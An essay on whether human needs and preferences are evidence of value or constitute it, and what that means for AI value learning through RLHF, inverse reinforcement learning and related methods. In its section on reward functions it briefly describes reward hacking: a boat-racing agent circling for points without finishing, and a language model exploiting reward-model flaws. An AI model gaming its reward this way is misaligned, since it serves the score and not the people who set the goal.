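# Are Human Needs Evidence of Values, or Do They Constitute Them? The Question for AI Value Learning

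## Needs, preferences, values and how an AI system learns them

Value learning is the part of AI alignment research in which engineers design a system to infer what people need or prefer from their behaviour, statements or feedback, and to act on that inference, instead of specifying its goal in advance. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether needs and preferences are evidence of value or constitute it. On the evidential reading, a need or preference is a fallible sign of value that exists independently of it. On the constitutive reading, the need or preference is itself what makes something valuable, or what obliges someone to provide it. The two readings often lead to the same action, but they lead to different ones when a person's needs change or when the system's estimate of what is good for someone conflicts with that person's own.

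In a hypothetical case, Mara talks to an AI assistant for an hour late every night, about work, a television series and her sister. She has never said that she is lonely, but the system infers from the timing, length and subjects of the conversations that she needs company. It could keep talking for as long as she likes, suggest that she call her sister, ask her whether she is lonely, or not act on the inference.

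Developers want systems to draw inferences of this kind. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, asks the model to identify "what underlying need might be behind" a request.

### Three steps in one case

Getting from Mara's conversations to a conclusion about what the system should do takes three inferences: from her behaviour to a need, from the need to what is good for her, and from what is good for her to what anyone ought to do. Any one of these inferences can be wrong even if the other two are sound.

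The same behaviour can reflect different needs. An hour of talk at midnight fits loneliness, but also insomnia, a late shift, or a wish to practise English. Psychologists are cautious about inferring needs from behaviour even when they study the question directly. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. The review found that people do form connections that matter to them, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. A log of Mara's conversations is unlikely to settle the questions those studies left open.

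Even if the system is right that Mara needs company, getting it might not make her life better overall. She may have chosen to spend a year alone to finish a book, knowing what she would give up. Her need for company then conflicts with something she cares about more. Deciding which should take priority requires a view about what makes a life go well, which more data about her evenings will not provide.

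Finally, even if companionship would be good for Mara, we still need to ask who should provide it. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that one person's good does not settle what anyone ought to do, since stealing may be in my interest and I am still not entitled to steal. Philosophers also disagree about who has to respond to a need like Mara's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, one view holds that only those already connected to a person have a duty to meet her psychological needs. Kimberley Brownlee argues instead that the need for social connection creates a general duty to associate with socially deprived people when nobody else has a special responsibility for them. Both views concern duties between people, so they leave open whether a company that sells an assistant owes its users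 companionship, or some effort to help them find it elsewhere.

### Evidence and constitution

A doctor who finds that a patient has a temperature of 39 degrees may suspect an infection. The fever is evidence of the infection, but the two are separate. A patient can have an infection without a fever, or a high temperature without an infection, as in heatstroke. A drug that only lowers the temperature does not treat the infection.

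In an election, by contrast, the valid votes make one candidate the winner under the rules. Officials can miscount, so the announced tally is only evidence of how people voted, but there is no further fact about who won beyond the rules and the valid votes. If campaigners persuade enough people to vote the other way, they change the winner, whereas the drug changed only the thermometer reading.

The same fact can constitute one thing and be evidence of another. Votes make a candidate mayor, and they are also evidence, though usually weak, that the candidate will run the town well. So it makes little sense to ask whether votes are evidence or constitutive without saying what they are meant to be evidence of or to constitute. Mara's conversations are evidence that she needs company. If she does need it, her need might constitute a reason for somebody to keep her company, but be only evidence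 that her life would go better with more of it. A philosopher can therefore accept the constitutive reading at one step and the evidential reading at another without contradiction, and several do.

### Kinds of need

A need here is something a person must have to avoid harm or to reach some end, whether or not the person wants it. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, which people show in their choices or state outright. People want many things they do not need, and they can fail to want what they need, as the eating habits of young children show. If Mara would rather talk to the assistant than to her sister, that preference does not establish which of them, if either, she needs.

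Philosophers who write about needs insist on distinguishing them from desires because they think we generally have only weak reasons to satisfy other people's desires but much stronger reasons to meet their needs. Sceptics reply that the boundary moves. People once merely wanted refrigerators, central heating and internet access, and many now count them as needs. A need might then be just a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy.

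Needs also differ in why they matter. An arsonist needs a match, but that gives nobody a reason to hand one over. This need is instrumental, which means it matters only as much as the end it serves. The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that all needs were like this, so that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y", and only the Y is of moral interest. His account fits some cases well. If someone says that Mary needs a hat, it makes sense to ask what for, and the answer (to avoid sunburn) is informative. But nobody asks what a baby needs a clean nappy for. David Wiggins uses the term categorical for needs whose end, avoiding harm, is already part of what the word "need" means. Mara's need for someone to talk to could be of either kind. If she is rehearsing for a job interview, it is instrumental and lapses once the interview is over. If isolation is harming her, it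 is categorical.

Even a categorical need does not always call for action. Everyone has a standing need for sleep, which philosophers call "dispositional", but only a person who has gone without sleep has a present, or "occurrent", need that gives others a reason to offer a bed. Mara, like nearly everyone, very likely has a standing need for company. The system has to find out whether that need is unmet now, but a woman who has spent all day with friends may talk to an assistant at midnight in the same way as one who has seen nobody for a week.

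The last distinction is between a need and the things that meet it, its satisfiers. Two people may both need recreation, but one may meet the need by listening to music and the other only by walking in the mountains. Max-Neef, Elizalde and Hopenhayn, in *Development and Human Needs*, base a theory of economic development on this distinction. They list nine fundamental needs (subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom) and hold that these are the same in every culture and period, while satisfiers vary. They class even food as a satisfier of the need for subsistence rather than as a need. One satisfier can also meet several needs at once. A mother who breastfeeds her baby, for example, meets its needs for subsistence, protection, affection and identity.

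What the system has inferred about Mara is therefore less clear than it looks. The philosopher David Braybrooke includes companionship in his list of basic needs. Max-Neef and his co-authors do not, and would presumably treat it as one way of meeting the needs for affection and participation. On that view, the system has mistaken a satisfier for a need, and other things might meet her needs as well or better.

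The distinction matters even if Braybrooke is right, because an assistant might be a poor satisfier of a real need for company. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely relative to the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the AI. The study bears only indirectly on Mara, since 84.4% of participants named productivity as their most frequent use, and an assistant that displaces a chat with a colleague may not displace any company for someone who is alone at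 midnight anyway. But it does show that a need can be better met when people use a system less.

### How a system learns what to aim for

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The rule that assigns the rewards is called the reward function, and whoever writes it decides what the system pursues. Writing a good one is hard. Gabriel gives the example of researchers who trained a system to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The system drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

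In inverse reinforcement learning, the designers supply examples of behaviour, and the system searches for a reward function that this behaviour would maximise. In Mara's case, it would look for whatever her evenings seem to be aimed at. But many reward functions fit any given record of behaviour. One that rewards company fits Mara's evenings, and so does one that rewards putting off sleep. To choose between them, the system needs assumptions about how rationally Mara pursues what she wants, which it cannot get from her behaviour alone.

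Developers of chat assistants rely more on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs directly. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out its simplest form in four steps:

1. Human annotators rank different outputs of a language model by some criterion, for instance how harmful they are.
2. If several annotators ranked the same output, the developers combine their judgments, perhaps by majority rule.
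3. From the rankings the developers build a reward model, which can give a score to any output the language model might produce.
4. They use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

The mathematics of the reward model is short, and it helps to show what the rankings can and cannot establish. Write r(x, y) for the score of a response y to a prompt x. Most developers, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, assume that the chance of an annotator preferring response a to response b depends only on the gap between the two scores:

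P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(x, a) − r(x, b)

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If response a scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The developers then choose the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Since the formula uses only the gaps between scores, adding ten points to every score changes nothing. The rankings can therefore show that people prefer one response to another, but not whether either is good. During the final step, the developers usually also penalise the language model for departing far from its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may exploit flaws in the reward model and get high scores for bad answers.

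Liu and colleagues treat the annotators' choices as noisy observations of a hidden utility, so a choice is evidence of what the annotator prefers. The formula leaves open whether the preferred response is better and, if so, whether the preference makes it better. In one of their examples, an annotator sees two answers to a question about who is president of South Africa and prefers the one that names Cyril Ramaphosa to the one that names Jacob Zuma. That preference is plausibly a sign of accuracy. Another annotator might pick the warmer of two replies to a lonely user simply because it is more pleasant to read. Both choices go into the reward model in the same form. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes this complaint about InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. Annotators considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, and the developers then collapsed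 their feedback into a single reward signal.

Newer methods change how the language model is trained but still treat preferences as something already there to be found. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and some developers now take the comparisons from another AI model. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) disputes the assumption that preferences already exist, arguing that people partly form them while interacting with the system.

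### What the system should be aligned with

Learning methods need a target. Gabriel's 2020 essay set out six candidates that researchers still use as a starting point. The right-hand column applies them to Mara.

| Target | The system does | With Mara, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | She types "keep talking", and it talks until she stops it |
| Expressed intentions | what she means by what she says | It takes "keep talking" to mean for a while, not until dawn |
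| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | She comes back every night, so it offers more of the same |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if she were rational and informed | It asks what she would choose if she knew how the late nights affect her |
| Interest or well-being | what is best for her, objectively speaking | It encourages her to see people, if that is what she needs |
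| Values | what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | It also weighs what she and others are entitled to |

Gabriel's list includes needs under interest or well-being, where a system would pursue the sorts of things that fulfil human needs. Each target has problems. People's behaviour reveals preferences for things that harm them, and people who have been deprived may have learned to want little. Correcting preferences for ignorance and poor reasoning does not help when someone is well informed and still wants to do harm. Interests leave out what people owe one another. Gabriel favours moral principles, which can combine several of the other targets, and thinks the main task is to find a fair way for people who disagree to choose them.

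Current practice also mixes the targets. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, deeper goals and unstated standards, as well as the user's autonomy and long-term wellbeing. They discuss a case close to Mara's, in which a person relies on Claude for emotional support. Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. On their account, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. This guidance is workable and compatible with either reading. Mara's endorsement might matter because, after reflection, she is a good judge of what is good for her, or because her endorsement is what makes it good.

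Much of the research literature does not address whether human needs are evidence of values or constitute them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a substitute for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation, in which the system tries to maximise a single quantity representing what people value. Only 9% based values on principles. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Smart and colleagues gathered the sample by following citations from four well-known papers, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so it probably leans towards preference-based methods. Their readers also agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, which is only modestly better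 than chance given how lopsided the answers were.

In a separate review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) analysed 172 papers published up to November 2023. They also judged the definitions of value alignment in them to be diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. They had themselves accepted preferences as a viable expression of values before the survey began, as they explain in the review's 2025 preprint.

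In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) describes the working assumption that a machine aligned with preferences is thereby aligned with values, and traces it to economics, where preference satisfaction has long served as a proxy for welfare. A proxy is a kind of evidence, but a field that never checks it against anything else is in practice treating it as the thing it stands for. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) allows that preference judgments can be evidence about values but denies that the two are interchangeable.

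There are four main positions on how needs and preferences relate to value. The first holds that needs create obligations, so Mara's unmet need for company is already a reason for someone to act. This view draws on Wiggins's account of categorical needs. The second holds that preferences make things good for people, so company is good for Mara because she wants it, or would want it if she were well informed. The third holds that needs and preferences are only evidence of a good that does not depend on them, a view the philosopher Daniel Hausman defends for preferences. The fourth holds that people's judgments also carry authority, which Coyne distinguishes from evidence. On this view, a decision by Mara, or by a group with the standing to decide, can bind the system even when it is not evidence of a correct answer.

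## The view that needs themselves create obligations

If someone asks a passer-by why she gave a stranger water, "because he needed it" is usually a complete answer. Philosophers who hold that needs create obligations think we are right to accept it. On their view, the stranger's need itself makes helping him obligatory, and is not just evidence that helping him would serve some further value. Reader, in the introduction to *Needs and Moral Necessity* (2007), argues that moral philosophers have looked for the source of such duties in the wrong places, including the helper's feelings and rational will. We must help people in need, she writes, "because they really need us to".

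The view would explain why needs seem to give other people stronger reasons to act than preferences do. If John has a migraine and needs a painkiller, anyone with a spare one has a reason to offer it. His need looks like a plain fact, yet it seems to call for a response. Whether any fact can settle what people ought to do is itself disputed.

### Harm as part of the meaning of "need"

In the 1960s, planners proposed new ring roads for London and calculated that small time savings for a vast number of motorists outweighed the destruction of other people's homes and communities. Reader recounts in *A Philosophy of Need* that this outraged David Wiggins and led him to look for arguments that sceptics about need could not ignore. He arrived at what he calls the Limitation Principle, which holds that it is unjust to sacrifice one citizen's vital needs to satisfy the mere desires of a larger number.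 The principle requires that vital needs differ in kind from strong desires.

Wiggins begins his argument with language. We can agree that Mary needs $200 to buy a dress and still say that she doesn't need $200, because she doesn't need the dress. He concludes that "need" has two senses. In the instrumental sense, a speaker can fill in any purpose, while in the categorical sense the purpose is always to avoid harm.

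Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, reconstructs the definition in terms of the futures that could realistically follow from the present. A person needs something if she escapes harm in at least one of these futures and has that thing in every one where she escapes harm. "Realistically" excludes futures that are economically or technologically far-fetched, and also those that depend on unacceptable acts. For example, someone without shoes needs money to buy them partly because stealing them is unacceptable. Moral standards therefore help determine what people need, even on an account meant to derive moral claims from needs.

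Wiggins thinks some categorical needs matter more than others. He asks how grave the harm would be if the need went unmet (its badness, which he separates from its urgency), whether the need is entrenched, meaning that it would be hard to change the person or the situation so that the need went away, and whether something else would do instead. A need is vital if leaving it unmet would be bad, it is entrenched, and it has scarcely any substitute. A diabetic's need for insulin easily meets all three conditions. The need for a motorway to reach the supermarket does not, because people need access to the things they use often, and planners could provide that by putting the shops somewhere else. If isolation is damaging Mara's health, her need for company may well be vital, but her need for this particular assistant almost certainly isn't.

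The argument from meaning is limited because a word's meaning cannot create a duty by itself. A language could have a verb that meant "must have in order to win", but learning that verb would not give anyone a duty to help people win. If categorical needs carry moral weight, they do so because harm matters, and the word "need" carries that weight because anyone who uses it in this sense is already saying that a person would be harmed without the thing needed.

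### Needs that rest on desires

Harry Frankfurt approaches the same problem from the side of the will. He asks what a need must be like to deserve more moral weight than a desire, and, as *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out, he sorts needs into three classes:

- Free volitional needs, where a person needs something only to satisfy a desire that she could give up. A collector needs one more stamp to complete a set, but she could stop collecting.
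- Constrained volitional needs, where the desire is one that she cannot get rid of, as in addiction.
- Non-volitional needs, which do not depend on desires at all, such as a sick person's need for medicine.

The collector can avoid her loss by giving up the desire, so refusing her causes no unavoidable harm. Her need also matters only because she wishes to complete the set, and it would be strange if it counted for more than that wish. The addict and the patient cannot avoid their loss this way. Frankfurt thinks that both are harmed if they go without, and that only needs like theirs have the special force people associate with the word "need".

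Addiction is the hardest of these cases for the view that needs oblige others to meet them. An addict who goes without the drug suffers, but one who gets it may suffer more in the end. Frankfurt's classification explains why the addict's situation calls for a response, but it does not show that the response should be to supply the drug. His account of harm does not settle that question either. According to Colton, Frankfurt understands harm as becoming worse off over time, so that a patient in a stable but bad condition suffers further harm for as long as she lacks a cure. This leaves unclear how to count a treatment that helps only a little, or one that helps now but makes the patient worse off later.

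Frankfurt himself denies, in his 1984 essay *Necessity and desire*, that every need takes priority over every desire. People often act sensibly when they sacrifice something they need, even badly, for something they merely want, as Griffin's scholars do when they prefer a library extension to exercise equipment. A need can therefore create a reason to help, but other reasons can outweigh it.

### Moral theory that starts from needs

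Brock and Reader (2002), in *Needs-Centred Ethical Theory*, go further than Wiggins or Frankfurt. They argue that the dominant moral theories, which start from good consequences, duties or virtues, cannot capture the moral significance of needs. In *Needs, Moral Demands and Moral Theory* (2004), they rest the argument on simple, ordinary cases in which one person sees that another needs something and provides it. They think philosophers overlook what these cases involve because they spend most of their time on unusual dilemmas. They also hold that attempts to replace need with value, duty, virtue or care are unsatisfactory. They mean severe needs, where the being in need cannot go on as it is unless someone meets the need.

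The simple cases show how often people use the language of need in ordinary moral life, but they are weaker evidence that other theories fail. A utilitarian can describe giving water to a thirsty man as relieving his suffering without obviously leaving anything out. To show that something is missing, Brock and Reader would need a case in which a rival theory gives the wrong answer. The London ring roads are a better candidate, because adding up small benefits led the planners to discount severe losses. But an opponent could avoid that mistake by giving extra weight to the worst-off, without mentioning need.

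Reader adds a condition about who has to act. She holds that a need "only constitutes an actual moral demand in the context of a moral relationship". This explains why a hungry child's need falls first on her parents. It also helps with the worry that there are far more unmet needs in the world than anyone could attend to. Rescue is harder to explain, because most people think that a passer-by must help a drowning stranger if she can do so with little effort or risk, even though they have no relationship. Reader replies that even a very brief encounter is a relationship of the relevant kind. But passers-by have the same duty to someone who has fallen unconscious, when the "encounter" consists only of being nearby. The entry *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* concludes that need alone can sometimes create an obligation, and suggests that it does so between strangers only when someone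 is at risk of death or serious bodily harm.

Reader's condition changes the constitutive reading but is compatible with it. Votes make somebody mayor only if people cast them in a properly held election, but their role is still constitutive. Similarly, a need and a relationship might together constitute an obligation that neither would create alone. The implications for Mara depend on what counts as a relationship. If an encounter is enough, a company whose product talks to her every night plausibly has some duty towards her. If strangers have duties only in cases of extreme need, and the company counts as a stranger, ordinary loneliness creates no such duty.

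### Which needs count

People claim to need very different things. Bedouin may say they cannot live even a minimally good life without camels, and young New Yorkers may say the same about good internet access. Anyone who thinks needs create obligations has to say which of these claims to take seriously. *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes tests for this from David Braybrooke, Len Doyal and Ian Gough, and David Miller. The table also shows where Mara's need for company would fall.

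| | What a person must be able to do | What she therefore needs | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braybrooke | Act as a citizen, parent, householder and worker | Among other things, food, water, rest, education, recognition, sexual activity, recreation and freedom from harassment | A basic need |
| Doyal and Gough | Take part without impairment in any form of life | Physical health and autonomy (the mental competence to deliberate and choose), served by twelve intermediate needs such as housing and economic security | "Significant primary relationships" are an intermediate need |
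| Miller | Live a minimally decent life in her own society | Basic needs, such as food, that are the same everywhere, and societal needs, such as literacy, that are not | Depends on what a decent life requires where she lives |

Each test starts from a view of the life that people must be able to lead and derives needs from it. Braybrooke's test, for example, derives them from four roles. A hermit has no use for three of these roles. Braybrooke can reply that the hermit still needs a real choice about whether to take them up, but that doesn't explain why these four roles matter and others, such as friend or worshipper, don't. Someone who thought the contemplative life was best would draw up a different list of needs because they would start from a different view of how people should live.

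Doyal and Gough try to avoid this by asking what people need for any form of life. Their two basic needs, health and autonomy, are hard to dispute, though a community that prized obedience might rank autonomy lower than they do. But in *A Theory of Human Need*, an essay on their book of the same name, Soper points out that the more abstract a theory's goals are, the less it offends relativists and the less it helps anyone make policy. Doyal and Gough's intermediate needs are more specific, which makes them more useful but also more open to challenge.

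Miller accepts that needs vary between societies but holds that they are still objective. This is reasonable up to a point, since whether a person can live decently in Norway without being able to read depends on facts about Norway. But a society's idea of a decent life can itself be unjust. In a town where nobody expects girls to learn to read, it is hard to say on Miller's account that the girls need literacy, unless decency requires literacy everywhere. Boss sees a pattern in such difficulties, arguing in *Needs in Political Theory* that analytical theories of need end up in either an abstract naturalism or an arbitrary cultural relativism.

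This does not prove that needs are only evidence of values, because a need might create a duty even though we cannot tell which needs do so without a theory of harm. But designers who give an AI system a list of human needs still rely on a judgment about what a good or decent life is, because whoever wrote the list had to make one.

### Barry's objection

If Brian Barry is right that "A needs X" always means "A needs X in order to Y", the case for supplying X can only be as good as the case for Y. Barry conceded that in some central cases the context limits Y to a narrow range, such as health, but he thought this changed nothing because the need was "still derivative" and the interesting questions all concerned the ends.

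Wiggins replies that in the categorical sense the sentence leaves nothing out, because the meaning of "need" already includes the avoidance of harm. Brandon rejects this reply in *The Philosophy of Need*. He compares needing with being to the left of something. "The church is to the left of the bank" is true or false only from some point of view, but people rarely mention the point of view because their listeners can guess it. Likewise, when a speaker says that a baby needs changing and names no purpose, listeners assume the purpose is survival and the avoidance of harm, because these are the only purposes they can assume without special knowledge of the case. On this account, one sense of the word, with a default purpose, explains everything that Wiggins's two senses explain.

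Brandon also thinks that naming the purpose leads to better arguments about policy. Officials who said that the country needed more motorways meant that life could not otherwise go on much as before, not that people would come to serious harm without them. Wiggins interprets the claim in the categorical sense, which makes it false. Brandon would rather find the purpose for which it is true and then ask whether that purpose is worth the cost. Leaving the purpose unstated also helps people who want to give as little as possible. In *King Lear*, the king's daughters ask whether he needs his hundred knights, and he plainly does not if needing means needing for survival.

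Brandon's account of what the word "need" means seems better than Wiggins's, since it is simpler and fits the same examples. But Brandon comes to doubt that the dispute is mainly about meaning. He and Wiggins disagree about how important the various purposes are, and above all about whether avoiding serious harm should take priority over the others. A philosopher can accept Barry's analysis of the sentence and still hold that one of the purposes Y can stand for creates obligations whenever it applies.

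### Instrumentalism and absolutism

McLeod (2015), in *Two Philosophies of Needs*, moves the argument from words to the needs themselves. Instrumentalists hold that all needs depend on ends, goals or purposes, and absolutists hold that some do not. McLeod attributes four theses to the instrumentalists:

1. Whenever someone needs something, there is something she needs it for.
2. Every true sentence of the form "A needs X" is short for "A needs X in order to F".
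3. F is always an end, a goal or a purpose.
4. Every need exists only because of some end, goal or purpose.

Instrumentalists usually argue for the fourth thesis by pointing out that it always makes sense to ask what a thing is needed for. McLeod replies that an absolutist can agree. A person may need something for an outcome, such as staying alive, that need not be anyone's goal. A man needs oxygen to breathe whether or not he wants to breathe. So the first thesis can be true while the third and fourth are false, and even the first three together do not entail the fourth.

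McLeod's main counterexample to instrumentalism is plants. If "ends" are things that a mind pursues, instrumentalism implies that a plant has only the needs that gardeners confer on it by wanting it to grow. That is hard to believe, since a wild plant needs water even in a forest that nobody has ever seen. If "ends" also include natural functions, such as the function of a root, instrumentalism would explain the plant's need for water by the root's function. But that function makes sense because the plant needs water, so it cannot create the need. Human infants raise a similar problem. They need food to develop the capacity to form goals, so that need can hardly depend on goals they do not yet have.

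This is a strong argument that some needs exist independently of anyone's purposes, but it does not show that those needs oblige anyone, and McLeod does not claim that it does. A thistle in a vegetable bed needs water just as the lettuces do, but the gardener has no obligation to water it. Conversely, Frankfurt thinks that a person needs something only as an indispensable condition for some end, which is why McLeod counts him among the instrumentalists, yet he gives two classes of need a special moral force. Whether needs depend on ends is therefore a separate question from whether they create obligations, although Barry conflates the two in his objection.

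### Whether needs add anything to harm

Fletcher's *Needing and Necessity* raises a different doubt, which does not depend on all needs being instrumental. He distinguishes moderate needs theorists, who think one class of needs is especially significant, from ambitious ones such as Brock and Reader, who think this class is fundamental to morality and cannot be explained in other terms. He defends much of the moderate position and rejects the ambitious one.

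Fletcher starts from the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "must", in which the word has a single meaning that speakers combine with different standards, such as the law, morality or the laws of nature. Fletcher thinks "needs" works the same way. "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" means that in every possible situation in which the election follows the rules and she wins, she has 2,383 delegates. "Hillary needs water" has the same structure, but the speaker leaves the standard unstated, and Fletcher asks what it could be.

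The requirement might come from morality, so that "Hillary needs water" would mean that morality requires her to have water. But then her need could not explain why anyone ought to give her water, because it would be the same requirement in other words. This reading also conflicts with the case of an unconscious, badly dehydrated person with nobody in reach, who still needs water although no one is in a position to have a duty to provide it.

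The standard might instead be Hillary's own good. Fletcher thinks the most plausible version is that she needs whatever she must have to avoid harm. This explains why her need matters morally, since harm does. It also means that we can restate any claim about her need as a claim about harm, so we "don't need needs-talk," as Fletcher puts it, and Brock and Reader are wrong to think that need is irreducible.

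If that is right, it defeats the ambitious theory, but it does not make needs evidence of values. If we stopped using the word "winner" and spoke only of who received the most valid votes, the votes would still settle the election. Similarly, the fact that someone will die without water can create an obligation whether we say "he will die without water" or "he needs water". On Fletcher's argument, the obligation remains, but its source is the harm rather than the need. For lack of space, he does not examine the possibility that the relevant standard is biological. McLeod's account of what organisms need could fill that gap, but it would bring back the problem of the thistle.

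If needs are reduced to harm, it becomes important to say how much harm a person must face to be in need. Fletcher imagines Felipe, whose life is flourishing until he develops an illness that only a transplant can treat. Without one he would survive and could still run his own life, but he would have moderate pain for long periods and much less enjoyment. Felipe surely needs the transplant, so a threshold set at survival, or at the bare ability to act, is too low. Fletcher therefore prefers to count any harm at all. But then even someone whose life would slip from superb to excellent needs whatever would prevent it. Nearly everyone would have needs of this kind, and it is no longer clear why they should come before other people's preferences.

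### A recent analysis of having a need

Colton tries to define exactly how a need relates to the quality of a person's life, and begins with the faults in Wiggins's definition. Someone stranded in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt needs warm clothes and needs a fire, but in some possible futures only the clothes save her, and in others only the fire does. Because she has neither thing in every future in which she escapes harm, Wiggins's definition implies that she needs neither, only something that will keep her warm or get her out. It also implies that a patient needs to skip a painful dental appointment, because she gets through tomorrow unharmed only if she skips it.

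Colton replaces possible futures with a comparison between two of them, the one that would follow if the person got the thing and the one that would follow if she did not. Let s be the level at which life counts as satisfactory. A person now needs P to happen if and only if both of these conditions hold:

(i) for some stretch of time from now on, her life without P would on average be below s, and worse than it would be with P

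(ii) the rest of her life as a whole would be worse without P than with it

Suppose s is 5 on a ten-point scale. Someone with a headache would spend the next two hours at 2 without a painkiller and at 4 with one, and nothing later would change. Both conditions hold, so she needs the painkiller even though it does not bring her up to 5. Skipping the dentist meets the first condition because it spares her a bad hour, but fails the second because it leads to months of toothache. A treat that lifts a pleasant evening from 7 to 9 fails the first condition. For dangers that may never happen, Colton uses expected values instead, so a person needs to keep away from a bomb with a 70% chance of going off, even though she might walk past it unhurt.

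The analysis handles these cases well, but the result depends heavily on s. Colton suggests setting s at the level where we would ordinarily say that someone's life is going well, partly because we ask about people's unmet needs when we hear that they are not quite doing well and stop asking when we hear that they are. This is much higher than Miller's minimally decent life. Felipe then has his need as long as the illness would take him below that level. Mara's case also becomes easier, since she needs company even if her evenings are only somewhat lonely, provided that company would make her life better overall.

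Such a broad notion of need cannot create much obligation on its own, and Colton does not claim that it does. If a god could turn one person's good year into a blissful one by letting a stranger's migraine last five minutes longer, perhaps the god ought to do it, even though the stranger needs relief and the other person does not need bliss. Colton does not settle how much moral force needs have, and instead asks why it matters more to bring a life closer to good than to improve one that is already good. Anyone can ask that question without using the word "need". Colton also leaves open whether pleasure, flourishing or something else makes a life go well.

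### If only the ends matter

If Barry is right, the thing a person needs is a means to her end, as the painkiller is a means to John's relief, and the fact that she needs it is evidence that an end worth caring about may be at stake. An AI system built on this view would treat "Mara needs company" as incomplete until it found out what the company was for. If the answer was her health, the system could consider anything else that protected her health equally well. Much of this would also make sense to Wiggins, who asks whether a need has substitutes.

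The two views disagree about what a person needs after giving up the end that the need served. McLeod cites Per-Erik Liss, an instrumentalist about health care, who holds that a man no longer needs food once he has resolved to starve himself to death and no longer wants to eat. An absolutist holds that the man still needs food even though he refuses it, so his doctor has a reason to feed him that she must weigh against his refusal. If Liss is right, any reason she has to feed him must come from something other than his need. Mara's year alone with her book is a milder version of the same case. If needs depend on her ends, she no longer needs company once she has set aside everything it was for, and the system has nothing to raise with her. If isolation is harming her and Wiggins is right, she still needs company, and the system has a reason to tell her so, even if she has every right to ignore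 it.

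## The view that preferences make things good for people

If Mara has thought it over and would rather spend the year alone with her book than see more of her friends, many people would say that the year alone is better for her, whatever she may need. According to the preference theory of welfare, a person's good consists in getting what she prefers, so the year alone is better for Mara because she prefers it.

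The simplest version of this view is that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want, and that their lives go worse when they want something that does not happen (Heathwood 2014, *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*). A preference is satisfied once the thing preferred happens, whether or not the person feels anything. If Mara wants her sister's operation to succeed and it does, her preference is satisfied before anyone tells her.

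### Actual, informed and ideal preferences

People often prefer things that turn out badly for them, so most defenders of the theory restrict which preferences count. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, distinguishes three versions. On the actual version, a person's welfare consists in satisfying the preferences she happens to have. On the informed version, it consists in satisfying the preferences she can form from accurate information and considered judgment. On the ideal version, it consists in satisfying the preferences she would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. Unlike the ideal version, the informed version sets a standard that people can sometimes meet.

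The economist John Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, distinguishes manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. In his later paper *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he calls true preferences "informed", a word he borrowed from the philosopher James Griffin. But Fumagalli classes Harsanyi's 1977 definition as ideal and Griffin's as informed. The difference matters because some objections apply only to the ideal version.

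Harsanyi also explains that he relies on preferences rather than desires because desires alone do not show which of two things a person puts first. Jack, a heavy smoker, has decided to quit but keeps lighting up. His desire to smoke may feel more intense than his desire to quit, and it certainly has more effect on what he does. Yet he would prefer to have quit, and he has asked a doctor for help. An AI system that learned only from his purchases would wrongly conclude that he prefers to keep smoking.

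### Why preferences might make things good

Harsanyi's main argument rests on a principle he calls preference autonomy. In deciding what is good or bad for someone, he writes, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences." He considers Peter, who could become a mathematician or a historian and chooses history. An observer might say that Peter has misjudged his abilities or his job prospects. But Harsanyi thinks it would be out of place to tell Peter that he chose wrongly because mathematics is intrinsically more valuable, if Peter has no wish to choose on that basis. Harsanyi cannot see what a rational argument for applying that standard to Peter would look like.

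The theory also explains why a good life is more than a pleasant one. During his painful last illness, Freud refused strong painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being unable to think clearly. If his considered preference matters, his choice was probably not a mistake, as it would be if only pleasure and the absence of pain mattered.

Both cases rest on the idea, which the philosopher Peter Railton made influential, that nothing can be good for a person if she could never come to care about it, even if she were rational and knew what it was. Harsanyi gives the example of friendship, which would have no intrinsic value for solitary creatures who neither wanted company nor could enjoy it, even if they understood that friends can be useful.

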